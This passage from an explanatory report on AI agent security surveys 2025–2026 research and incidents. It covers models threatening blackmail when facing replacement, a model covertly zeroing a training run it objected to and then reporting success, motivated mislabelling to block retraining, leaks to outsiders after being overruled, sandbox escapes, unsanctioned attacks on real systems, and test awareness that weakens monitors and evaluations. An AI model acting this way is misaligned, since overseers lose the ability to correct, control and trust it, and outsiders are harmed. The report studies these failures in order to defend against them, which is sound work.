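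Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. A month earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models, again in simulation.

There is less outside evidence about Anthropic's own four incidents. METR, which had also examined the Hugging Face attack, signed an agreement to investigate them for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gave it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The eight weeks should have ended by early November unless the two sides extended them, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so most of the analysis of the four incidents still comes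 from Anthropic.

### What training contributed

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Milder forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for the models it examined. They did not become more common during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently.

In a rarer pattern that looks more like the PyPI case, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake. This happened in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". The websites were in fact simulated, and flaws in some tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely on simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

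Anthropic had developed some deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

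A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a saved copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and continued training it with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Anthropic has also run the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account of reward hacking lacked. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat in. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. This is better evidence than OpenAI had that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, although it comes from a simulation and a different company's model.

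### Repeating the test in simulation

Anthropic tested newer models in simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. This happened in 82 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, 31 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent with Claude Mythos 5.1.

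A rate of about 30 per cent is a clear improvement, but an organisation that runs many tests should still expect trouble. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of a severely harmful act and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in ten runs is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

or 97 per cent. Mythos 5, at 82 per cent, would reach the same figure after only two runs.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that runs are independent. If a model always misbehaved in three scenarios out of ten and never in the other seven, its overall rate would again be 30 per cent, but ten runs of one randomly chosen scenario would have only a 30 per cent chance of producing any harm. Real models probably fall between these two cases, so 97 per cent is likely to be too high for repeated runs of the same test.

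The 30 per cent figure may also not apply outside the simulation. Another model played the outside world and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often a real task is both impossible and vague about permission. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that attacks a simulated company because it recognises the simulation might not attack a real one.

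That isn't very reassuring, because in the Mythos 5 incident the model drew the same conclusion about the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

Models' awareness of being tested may be a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. This awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of that model's audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

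Anthropic ran a second set of simulations outside cybersecurity, giving models software tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's figure for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 was higher, at 70 per cent, although the company describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in this test.

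### Which safeguards would have caught the attacks

Anthropic ran several of its existing safeguards on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyberattacks, as used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
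| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

The filters' perfect record is of limited use because they reacted to the exercise's opening instructions, before the model had done anything, and so would have stopped the legitimate test as well. OpenAI had the same problem with ExploitGym. Auto mode let more ordinary work through, but it also let through most of what the internal research model did, because it looked like a normal exercise. The offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

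Anthropic has since built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, though it designed the monitor after it knew what they looked like.

Anthropic paused outside security testing of its unreleased models and resumed it under new rules, which it described in a 31 August account of its changes. By default, a test network must have no internet access. The organisation running the test must verify this before each evaluation, and must also confirm that the task has a solution. A monitor must watch each run live and end it if the model goes outside the test's limits.

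Prompts must now state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false, and a model that notices this has to work out what else in the prompt it can believe. The rules also require the monitor, because an instruction would not be enough by itself for a model like Mythos 5, which often carried on within three turns of a reminder.

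## Experiments in which models act against their own organisation

The Claude models in those incidents harmed outsiders while trying to finish an exercise. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on a different danger, in which a model acts against the organisation that deployed it. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment and compared it to an insider threat. The models used access that their fictional employers had given them, and nobody instructed them to do harm.

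### Blackmail and leaks at a fictional company

Sixteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers each played Alex, an agent that monitored a company's email and could send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, Alex learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the leaking scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and a competitor asked it for confidential blueprints.

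The researchers varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. In the goal conflict, Alex had standing instructions to serve American interests while the company was moving towards a global outlook. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times per model. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with conflict only |
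|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither motive, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. This control is especially important for the leaking scenario, which resembles prompt injection because an outsider asks for the blueprints by email. Without a conflict of goals, such a request almost never worked.

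The models also seem to have had different reasons for blackmail. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle only when it had an assigned goal to defend, so it may have been following a written instruction too zealously, like the lead agent in Irregular's simulated company. That can't explain the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, which usually blackmailed him even when it had no assigned goal and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities. In their reasoning, some models doubted this assurance and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not determine how much each contributed.

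Explicit prohibitions reduced the harmful behaviour but did not stop it. With both motives present, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent and leaking from 96 to 75 per cent. In the most artificial scenario, most of the models in the results would cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die.

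Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the blackmail to behaviour that Claude models learned in pretraining and that later training did not suppress enough. By this account, the blackmail is learned behaviour in the sense of the first section, and no developer had to reward it. Pretraining text presumably contains many stories in which someone facing a deadline uses a secret as leverage.

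Newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on one of them. But those scenarios have been public since 2025, so a low score is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a different scenario.

### Four failures found in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in new simulated workplace scenarios and described four kinds of failure.

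**Covert sabotage.** Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at a fictional version of Google DeepMind. It objected to a training run because it believed the run would stop a model from withdrawing its consent. The project lead overruled it. Gemini then found that the training program would load a stored file without checking it, so it replaced the numbers in the file that specified the change with zeros. The run finished normally but changed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the substitution only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved file.

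Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Ten other models never covertly sabotaged a run, but most sometimes blocked or altered one and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

**Assisting fraud.** A founder who was closing a startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide the payment from investors. GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from the company's list of assets, but refused to falsify the board minutes. The number of runs in which models tampered with records ranged from 0 of 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to all 20 for DeepSeek V4. This failure differs from the other three because the model obeyed its user. In some runs, however, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop.

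In an experiment on motivated mislabelling, models judged whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of 90 attempts. When told that developers would train against the "compliant" label instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3 per cent of attempts. The transcripts were the same, so the difference is good evidence that the model chose labels for their consequences. Some Claude models still gave wrong labels when they had an explicit option to decline.

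**Coaching a whistleblower.** In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked at a fictional version of Anthropic that was preparing to publish a misleading safety result. The model raised the problem internally, but leadership told it to drop the matter and went ahead with publication. It then tried to email outside auditors. When the software blocked the message, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably count this kind of coaching, but in 260 runs they found nine cases in which a model itself sent confidential information outside its organisation.

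These rates cannot be used to rank the models. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 16 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The researchers had also refined each scenario against particular models, which makes those models look worse. The mislabelling transcripts all involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower error rates of other companies' models do not show that those models are more honest judges in general.

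### Contrived scenarios

The most common objection to the 2025 experiments is that the researchers left the models hardly any alternative to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They acknowledge that placing the affair right next to the shutdown plan may have prompted the models to use it, because a detail placed so prominently seems meant to be used.

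All this makes 96 per cent useless as an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a real employer. That depends on two quantities:

P(blackmail) = P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation)

The experiments measured how often models act against their organisation once they are in a situation like those tested. Nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use. They are probably very rare, but an agent may handle an enormous number of tasks. For illustration, if Claude Opus 4 met one in every ten million tasks, a billion tasks would produce 100 of these situations and about 96 blackmail attempts. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved this way.

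A somewhat similar case has since occurred. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent acted against a stranger rather than its owner, but no researcher had arranged the conflict or removed its other options.

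Another reply is that companies can change the situation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, cites evidence that the blackmail rate falls substantially when escalation controls direct a problem to people. It adds that the underlying tendency remains. An employer can therefore give an agent a proper way to object, but shouldn't assume that every agent will always have one.

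### Models that suspect a test

If a model can detect that Kyle is fictional, its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real executive. To examine this, the 2025 researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. Its output described the situation as a test in 64.8 per cent of 500 runs and as real in 21.4 per cent. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of the runs it described as a test and 55.1 per cent of those it described as real.

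The results suggest that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, which would mean that tests underestimate the danger. They do not establish this, because the researchers did not control whether the model concluded that the scenario was real. When the model was already heading towards blackmail, it might also have been more likely to describe the scenario as real, and its written reasoning may not reflect what drove the decision.

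In a later experiment, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Unless the suppression also disturbed something else, awareness of the test had been preventing some blackmail. Some of the improvement in newer models may therefore appear only in situations that look like tests, though 7 per cent is still far below Claude Opus 4's rates.

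The effect does not always go in this direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model, and was also the worst saboteur. It sabotaged the project covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. In the incidents described in the previous section, Mythos 5 attacked real systems after persuading itself that they were simulated. Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by adjusting results by a fixed amount.

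### How far the insider analogy goes

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo for US policymakers, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that organisations should treat AI models as insiders. They point out that the official US definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" through authorised access, so it doesn't matter whether a model has intentions. But most of the rules refer to a person or to personnel, so programmes built on them may overlook models.

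The memo calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is a reasonable description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whether a model or a person leaks it, but it is not a reasonable guide to prevention. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares the defences in more detail. Martin formerly headed the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

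Vetting a model is easier than vetting an employee in some respects. Martin and Mercer suggest that evaluations before deployment can replace background checks, and that a model card, the developer's summary of a model's purpose and test results, can serve as a kind of CV. Testers may be able to evaluate a model in a day. They can also repeat the same interview 500 times with a model that doesn't remember the earlier ones, and change a single sentence to see what difference it makes. Researchers have suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which no employer can do with a job applicant. But models change more abruptly than employees. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original model did, even though new training data could alter its behaviour.

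**Supervision** carries over well because software can record everything an agent does, but the supervisor has to check the work itself. In the sabotage scenario, the status report and the logs both indicated success. In another version, Gemini invented the measurements the team expected, and the project lead discovered the deception by comparing the saved models byte by byte.

**Separation of duties** means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it, as when one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. This protects a company because two people are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. If two reviewers each miss one act of sabotage in ten for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if the reviewers are copies of one model and miss it for the same reason, both will miss one in ten, even if a third copy is added.

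The mislabelling experiment shows how this could happen. Lynch and colleagues warn that a research agent might sabotage a training run it objected to, and that the model checking its work might share the objection and fail to report it. The two would not need to communicate. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other. This should help, although models trained on similar text may still share some flaws.

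A culture of reporting relies on colleagues who notice something odd and tell someone. OpenAI's agents almost never considered telling anyone during the Hugging Face attack. The model in the whistleblowing scenario did report its concern through the proper channels, until its superiors rejected the complaint. A company wants an agent that reports problems internally and then either accepts the answer or declines to continue. Developers have to train both how the agent reports and how it responds to the answer, because a model that reports more readily may also be more willing to go to outsiders.

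The analogy is weakest for deterrence. An employee who considers selling customer files knows that dismissal or prison may follow. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable. They list decommissioning as the equivalent of disciplinary action. Decommissioning does stop the system concerned, but the threat of it could make matters worse, because the prospect of replacement set off much of the blackmail in 2025. Punishing one copy also doesn't change how the others behave unless the developer retrains the model.

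Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86 per cent of runs in which it was threatened with replacement but had no conflict of goals. A few months before this result, in early 2025, Martin and Mercer thought an AI system was unlikely to become hostile solely because its owner was about to decommission it, on the grounds that language models are not self-aware. The blackmail happened only in simulation, and it does not show that the model was self-aware. If Anthropic's explanation is correct, patterns learned from human text are enough to produce the behaviour.

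### Can testing detect an insider?

Chu (2026) surveys papers up to April 2026 in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent whose training gave it subtly wrong goals without any outside adversary. Such an agent passes safety evaluations, performs correctly when monitored or tested, and misbehaves only in new situations. Chu concludes that, by definition, "no pre-deployment evaluation can detect" one.

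Whether this conclusion follows depends on what "passes safety evaluations" means. If the agent passes every test that anyone could devise, the conclusion is true by definition, but that doesn't show that any real model could pass them all. If the agent has passed only the tests its developer ran, another test might expose it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the ordinary test but sometimes did when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. A developer can run that kind of test before releasing a model.

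The definition also undermines Chu's remedy of continuous monitoring after deployment, because an agent that behaves well whenever someone monitors it would escape that too. Monitoring can work if the agent doesn't know when it is being watched, but then a sufficiently realistic test could work for the same reason. Chu's category also includes dormant backdoors, which usually do involve an adversary.

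A more modest version of the claim is correct and important. Passing tests does not prove that an agent will behave well in deployment. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each independent test, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That rate would still allow about 3,000 failures in a million real tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks and that the agent treats them alike, which may not hold if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Developers therefore need to monitor agents after deployment as well as test them beforehand.

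### Anthropic's rating of its own risk

Anthropic uses its models heavily for its own research, so it has to consider whether they could be insider threats. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the threat as a model that uses its access within an organisation to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. One example is altering the results of safety research.

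The report lists six ways this could happen:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
- hiding backdoors in code for future models to use
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- continuing to run inside the company without authorisation.

In the fourth, the model would take the place of the human attacker who plants behaviour in training. The threat model covers harm the model intends and harm that is a side effect of a misaligned action, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

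Anthropic separately assesses the chance that a model attempts such an action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview did not manage access controls, but its ordinary work gave it the opportunity for most of the actions on the list, so Anthropic could not rely on restricted access to make success unlikely. The assessment therefore relied largely on evidence about the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

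Anthropic's sabotage risk rating has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The April 2026 report called it very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

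The incidents therefore affected the rating, which a year of blackmail experiments had not done. Giving them more weight is defensible because they happened outside a simulation and showed what Anthropic calls a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". But they are only indirect evidence about insider threats, since a model could be reckless in this way without acting against its own organisation.

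The new rating also depends on judgements that are hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version, so they could assess its reasoning but not investigate the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and made no redactions.

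## Which defence would have stopped which case

The table below compares eight defences across nine of the cases. "Prevents" means the defence would have stopped the harm that occurred, and "limits" means it would have made the harm smaller or less likely. T (test) means somebody tried the defence, or something close to it, in an experiment, a replay or the incident itself. I (inference) means the judgement is based only on how the case unfolded. Every "no effect" entry is an inference.

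A defence counts only if the agent could still have done its job, because switching the agent off would prevent every case. A monitor that a developer built after studying an incident is rated "limits" at most for that incident. Binance is missing because the published facts don't show how the intruders controlled its AI tool.

"Planted command" is the backdoor that made agents download an attacker's program, "PyPI package" is Claude Mythos 5's attack during a test, and "Blackmail" is the 2025 simulation. Alerts compare an account's activity with its usual pattern, while monitoring examines what an agent does or writes. Isolation includes sandboxes and limits on which networks an account can log in from.

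| Defence | Snowflake | Drift | EchoLeak | Planted command | Replit | Police tip | Hugging Face | PyPI package | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login and rotation | Prevents (I) | Limits (T) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits (T) | Limits (I) | No effect |
| Least privilege | Limits (I) | Limits (T) | Limits (I) | Limits (I) | Prevents (I) | Prevents (I) | Limits (I) | Limits (I) | Limits (I) |
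| Alerts on unusual behaviour | Limits (I) | Limits (I) | No effect | Limits (I) | No effect | No effect | Limits (T) | Limits (I) | No effect |
| Separating instructions from data | No effect | No effect | Limits (T) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits (I) | No effect | No effect |
| Training-data provenance | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits (I) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
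| Isolation | Prevents (I) | Limits (I) | Prevents (I) | Prevents (I) | Prevents (I) | Prevents (I) | Limits (T) | Prevents (I) | No effect |
| Monitoring of actions and reasoning | No effect | No effect | Limits (I) | Limits (T) | Limits (T) | Limits (T) | Limits (T) | Limits (T) | Limits (I) |
| Changes to training | No effect | No effect | Limits (T) | Limits (T) | Limits (I) | Limits (I) | Limits (T) | Limits (T) | Limits (T) |

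All nine "prevents" entries are inferences, and all sixteen tested entries are "limits", partly because an untested defence can seem perfect. Isolation would have prevented the PyPI attack because the test network was open by mistake. OpenAI's agents were in a sandbox but escaped through the package service. A properly sealed network might have contained Mythos 5, but that model often tried to escape its sandbox in simulations, so the entry holds only if the model would not have found a flaw.

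Least privilege is rated "prevents" for Replit but only "limits" for blackmail because the two agents had different jobs. Replit's agent could have built the app without write access to the live contacts. The agent in the blackmail simulation had to read the company's mail and send messages. Giving it access to less of the mail might have hidden the executive's affair, but any agent that handles a company's correspondence will come across secrets.

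CaMeL, which separates instructions from data, stopped nearly all attacks in tests, but nobody appears to have tried it against EchoLeak. To stop EchoLeak, its policies would have to treat displaying an image as a way of sending data. CaMeL does not defend against the planted command, because the trigger can be ordinary words in the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted.

Provenance records help a developer find text that someone has tampered with, so they would be of little use against blackmail. Anthropic traces that behaviour to pretraining text, which can include ordinary work that nobody has altered, such as a novel about a blackmailer.

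Monitoring and changes to training limit the harm in all seven cases where a model's output determined the action, but neither prevents any of them. For example, later clean training didn't reliably remove the planted command. Neither defence helps in the Snowflake and Drift cases, where people used stolen credentials directly.

### Five harmful actions in half a million

Monitoring has to cope with far more agent actions than a security team could ever read. Suppose a company's agents take 500,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. On an average day:

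- True alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- False alarms: 499,995 × 0.001 ≈ 500
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 / 504.5 ≈ 0.9%

This is the same share as in the earlier example of login alerts. The agent monitor's false-alarm rate is a tenth of the login software's 1 per cent, but harmful actions are also ten times rarer among agent actions than stolen logins were among logins, so the two differences cancel out. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the team needs 42 hours of work a day to find four or five harmful actions. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000.

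Checking an agent alarm is also likely to take longer than checking a login alarm. When a login looks suspicious, an analyst can phone the employee and ask whether they logged in. With an agent, the analyst often knows which program acted but has to decide whether the action was right, which means reading the task and whatever the agent read before acting. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to extract.

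Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an AI agent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, points out that identity systems were built for people with stable roles and fairly predictable access. An agent may exist for one task, work across several organisations and then disappear. It leaves little history to compare with, and its next run may take a different route to the same result.

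Responding to an alarm can also be more disruptive when it involves an AI model. Locking an employee's account inconveniences one person, but suspending a model stops every agent that runs on it. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues in its guidance on AI incidents that existing response frameworks don't deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. An organisation that can't establish how far a problem extends may shut down much more than it needs to.

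Agents do offer one advantage, which is that software can hold a single action until someone has checked it. But false alarms then interrupt work. With a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, a task that takes 200 actions has a chance of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent, of stopping at least once for no good reason. Gekker and colleagues suggest letting an agent continue provisionally and undoing its work if a reviewer refuses permission. This could work for a change to a database, but not for an email that has already gone out.

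A better approach is to monitor fewer actions. Suppose only 5,000 of the 500,000 actions could do serious harm, and they include all five harmful ones. The same monitor would then raise about five false alarms and 4.5 true ones a day, so almost half the alarms would be real. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends sorting actions this way, by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Sorting them correctly is difficult, and submitting the Philadelphia police form might easily have ended up among the 495,000 harmless actions.

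### Whether established controls are enough

Security practitioners disagree about how much of this is new. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly describes AI systems in its guidance as "fundamentally IT systems" and advises organisations to protect them within their existing security frameworks.

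The best argument for this view is that established controls work even if nobody understands the model. An agent that can't write to the live database can't damage the data in it, whether it is acting on an injected instruction, a backdoor or its own bad judgement. An engineer can also check a permission in minutes, but no amount of testing can prove that a model will behave well.

The cases strongly support this argument. All nine "prevents" entries belong to multifactor login, least privilege or isolation, which organisations used long before language models. Ordinary security lapses also contributed to the most unusual incidents. Replit hadn't separated its databases, users' Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset, and Anthropic's practice networks were open to the internet.

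The opposing view is that organisations need a separate layer of defence for the model's own conduct. An access control allows or blocks a request regardless of the reason for it. Tighter file permissions might have stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from sabotaging the simulated training run. They couldn't stop an agent from doing poor research, or from sending a customer file that its job requires it to send.

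A model's behaviour can also change while its access stays the same. In Anthropic's reruns, Claude Opus 4.7 had the same tools and simulated network, but a note from the operator was enough to keep it away from the real company. This is good evidence that instructions and training deserve separate attention, although the effect of such a note may fade.

Defences are also harder to apply properly when an agent is looking for mistakes. Despite OpenAI's clean-up in early July, its agents were soon back on the internet. Being harder to break into than its neighbours can protect an organisation from most criminals, but not from hundreds of agents that are already inside and have days to search.

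Companies use separation of duties to guard against people who might misuse legitimate access. Gekker and colleagues doubt that this works when both the actor and the approver are AI agents, since the same malicious input may fool both. They therefore advise against relying mainly on agents to review each other.

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance instead recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adds a human only when the stakes are high. The mislabelling experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 supports Gekker and colleagues, although approval by several agents could still catch unrelated errors.

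The practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Gekker and colleagues believe that agents need new kinds of control, but they want most of them outside the model, such as short-lived identities with permissions for a single task. They would not object to separating Replit's databases. The remaining dispute is over how many resources to put into the model's conduct once the ordinary controls are in place.

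That depends on how often agents do harm through acts their jobs require. Among the nine cases in the table, only the blackmail case clearly fits, and it happened in a simulation. So far, the real incidents support those who trust established controls. But organisations tend to notice an incident when an agent deletes something or accesses a system it shouldn't. If a research agent quietly did bad work and the logs looked normal, nobody might ever report it, so the shortage of real cases is weak evidence that this kind of harm is rare.

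Some of the people who recommend new controls also sell them. Three of the research agenda's authors work for Irregular, and another co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. They disclose this. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

### How official and industry frameworks sort the cases

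Sources disagree on what a "rogue agent" is. In the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, it is an agent that someone has compromised, for instance by stealing its credentials or tampering with its model. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports a broader definition that includes compromised and misaligned agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, uses the term when describing official guidance that excludes agents acting on an attacker's instructions.

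The broader definition comes from OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software risks. In December 2025 it released a list for agents, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces with examples. EchoLeak appears under "Agent Goal Hijack" and the Replit deletion under "Rogue Agents", the last category. Most of the list concerns attacks, such as poisoned components and forged messages between agents, but "Cascading Failures" can happen without an attacker, since a false signal can spread through automated systems by accident.

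The reported definition describes rogue agents as acting "maliciously while appearing legitimate". This fits covert sabotage well, but not Replit's agent, which showed no sign of malice. The definition also groups compromised agents with misaligned ones, although a company might fix a compromised agent by removing the intruder and would need to retrain or replace a misaligned one.

OWASP's list is useful for memory poisoning, a case that falls between prompt injection and planted behaviour. An attacker gets false information or instructions into the notes that an agent keeps between tasks. The agent's behaviour then changes long after the original message, without any change to the model's weights. To end the danger, the company would have to find and clean the notes as well as delete the message.

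The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance has five classes of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. It doesn't assume an attacker, and its behaviour class covers agents that find loopholes or misrepresent what they have done. But that class also includes prompt injection and poisoned training data, and its main example, the deleted firewall logs, involves a malicious insider. Readers who remember the example more than the text might look for a malicious person in every case. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agency applied the guidance to the gym assistant.

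Raunak and Cihon (2026) drew a clearer distinction in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for a NIST workshop in May. They proposed two categories, each with its own programme of work. In the first, "AI under attack", someone compromises an AI system's security, as in prompt injection or data poisoning. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm from using an AI system or from its failure, including reward hacking.

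EchoLeak and the planted command belong in the first category, and Replit and the police tip in the second. But the second category also includes criminals using a model to help build a weapon, so it combines deliberate crimes with accidents that involve no attacker, and these call for different responses. In the presentation, NIST also asked whether existing incident guidance was sufficient, so it was treating the dispute about established controls as an open question.

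A 2021 white paper from In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, already sorted incidents by whether anyone intended them (In-Q-Tel, 2026). It listed backdoors and data poisoning as intentional, and unauthorised decisions and user error as unintentional.

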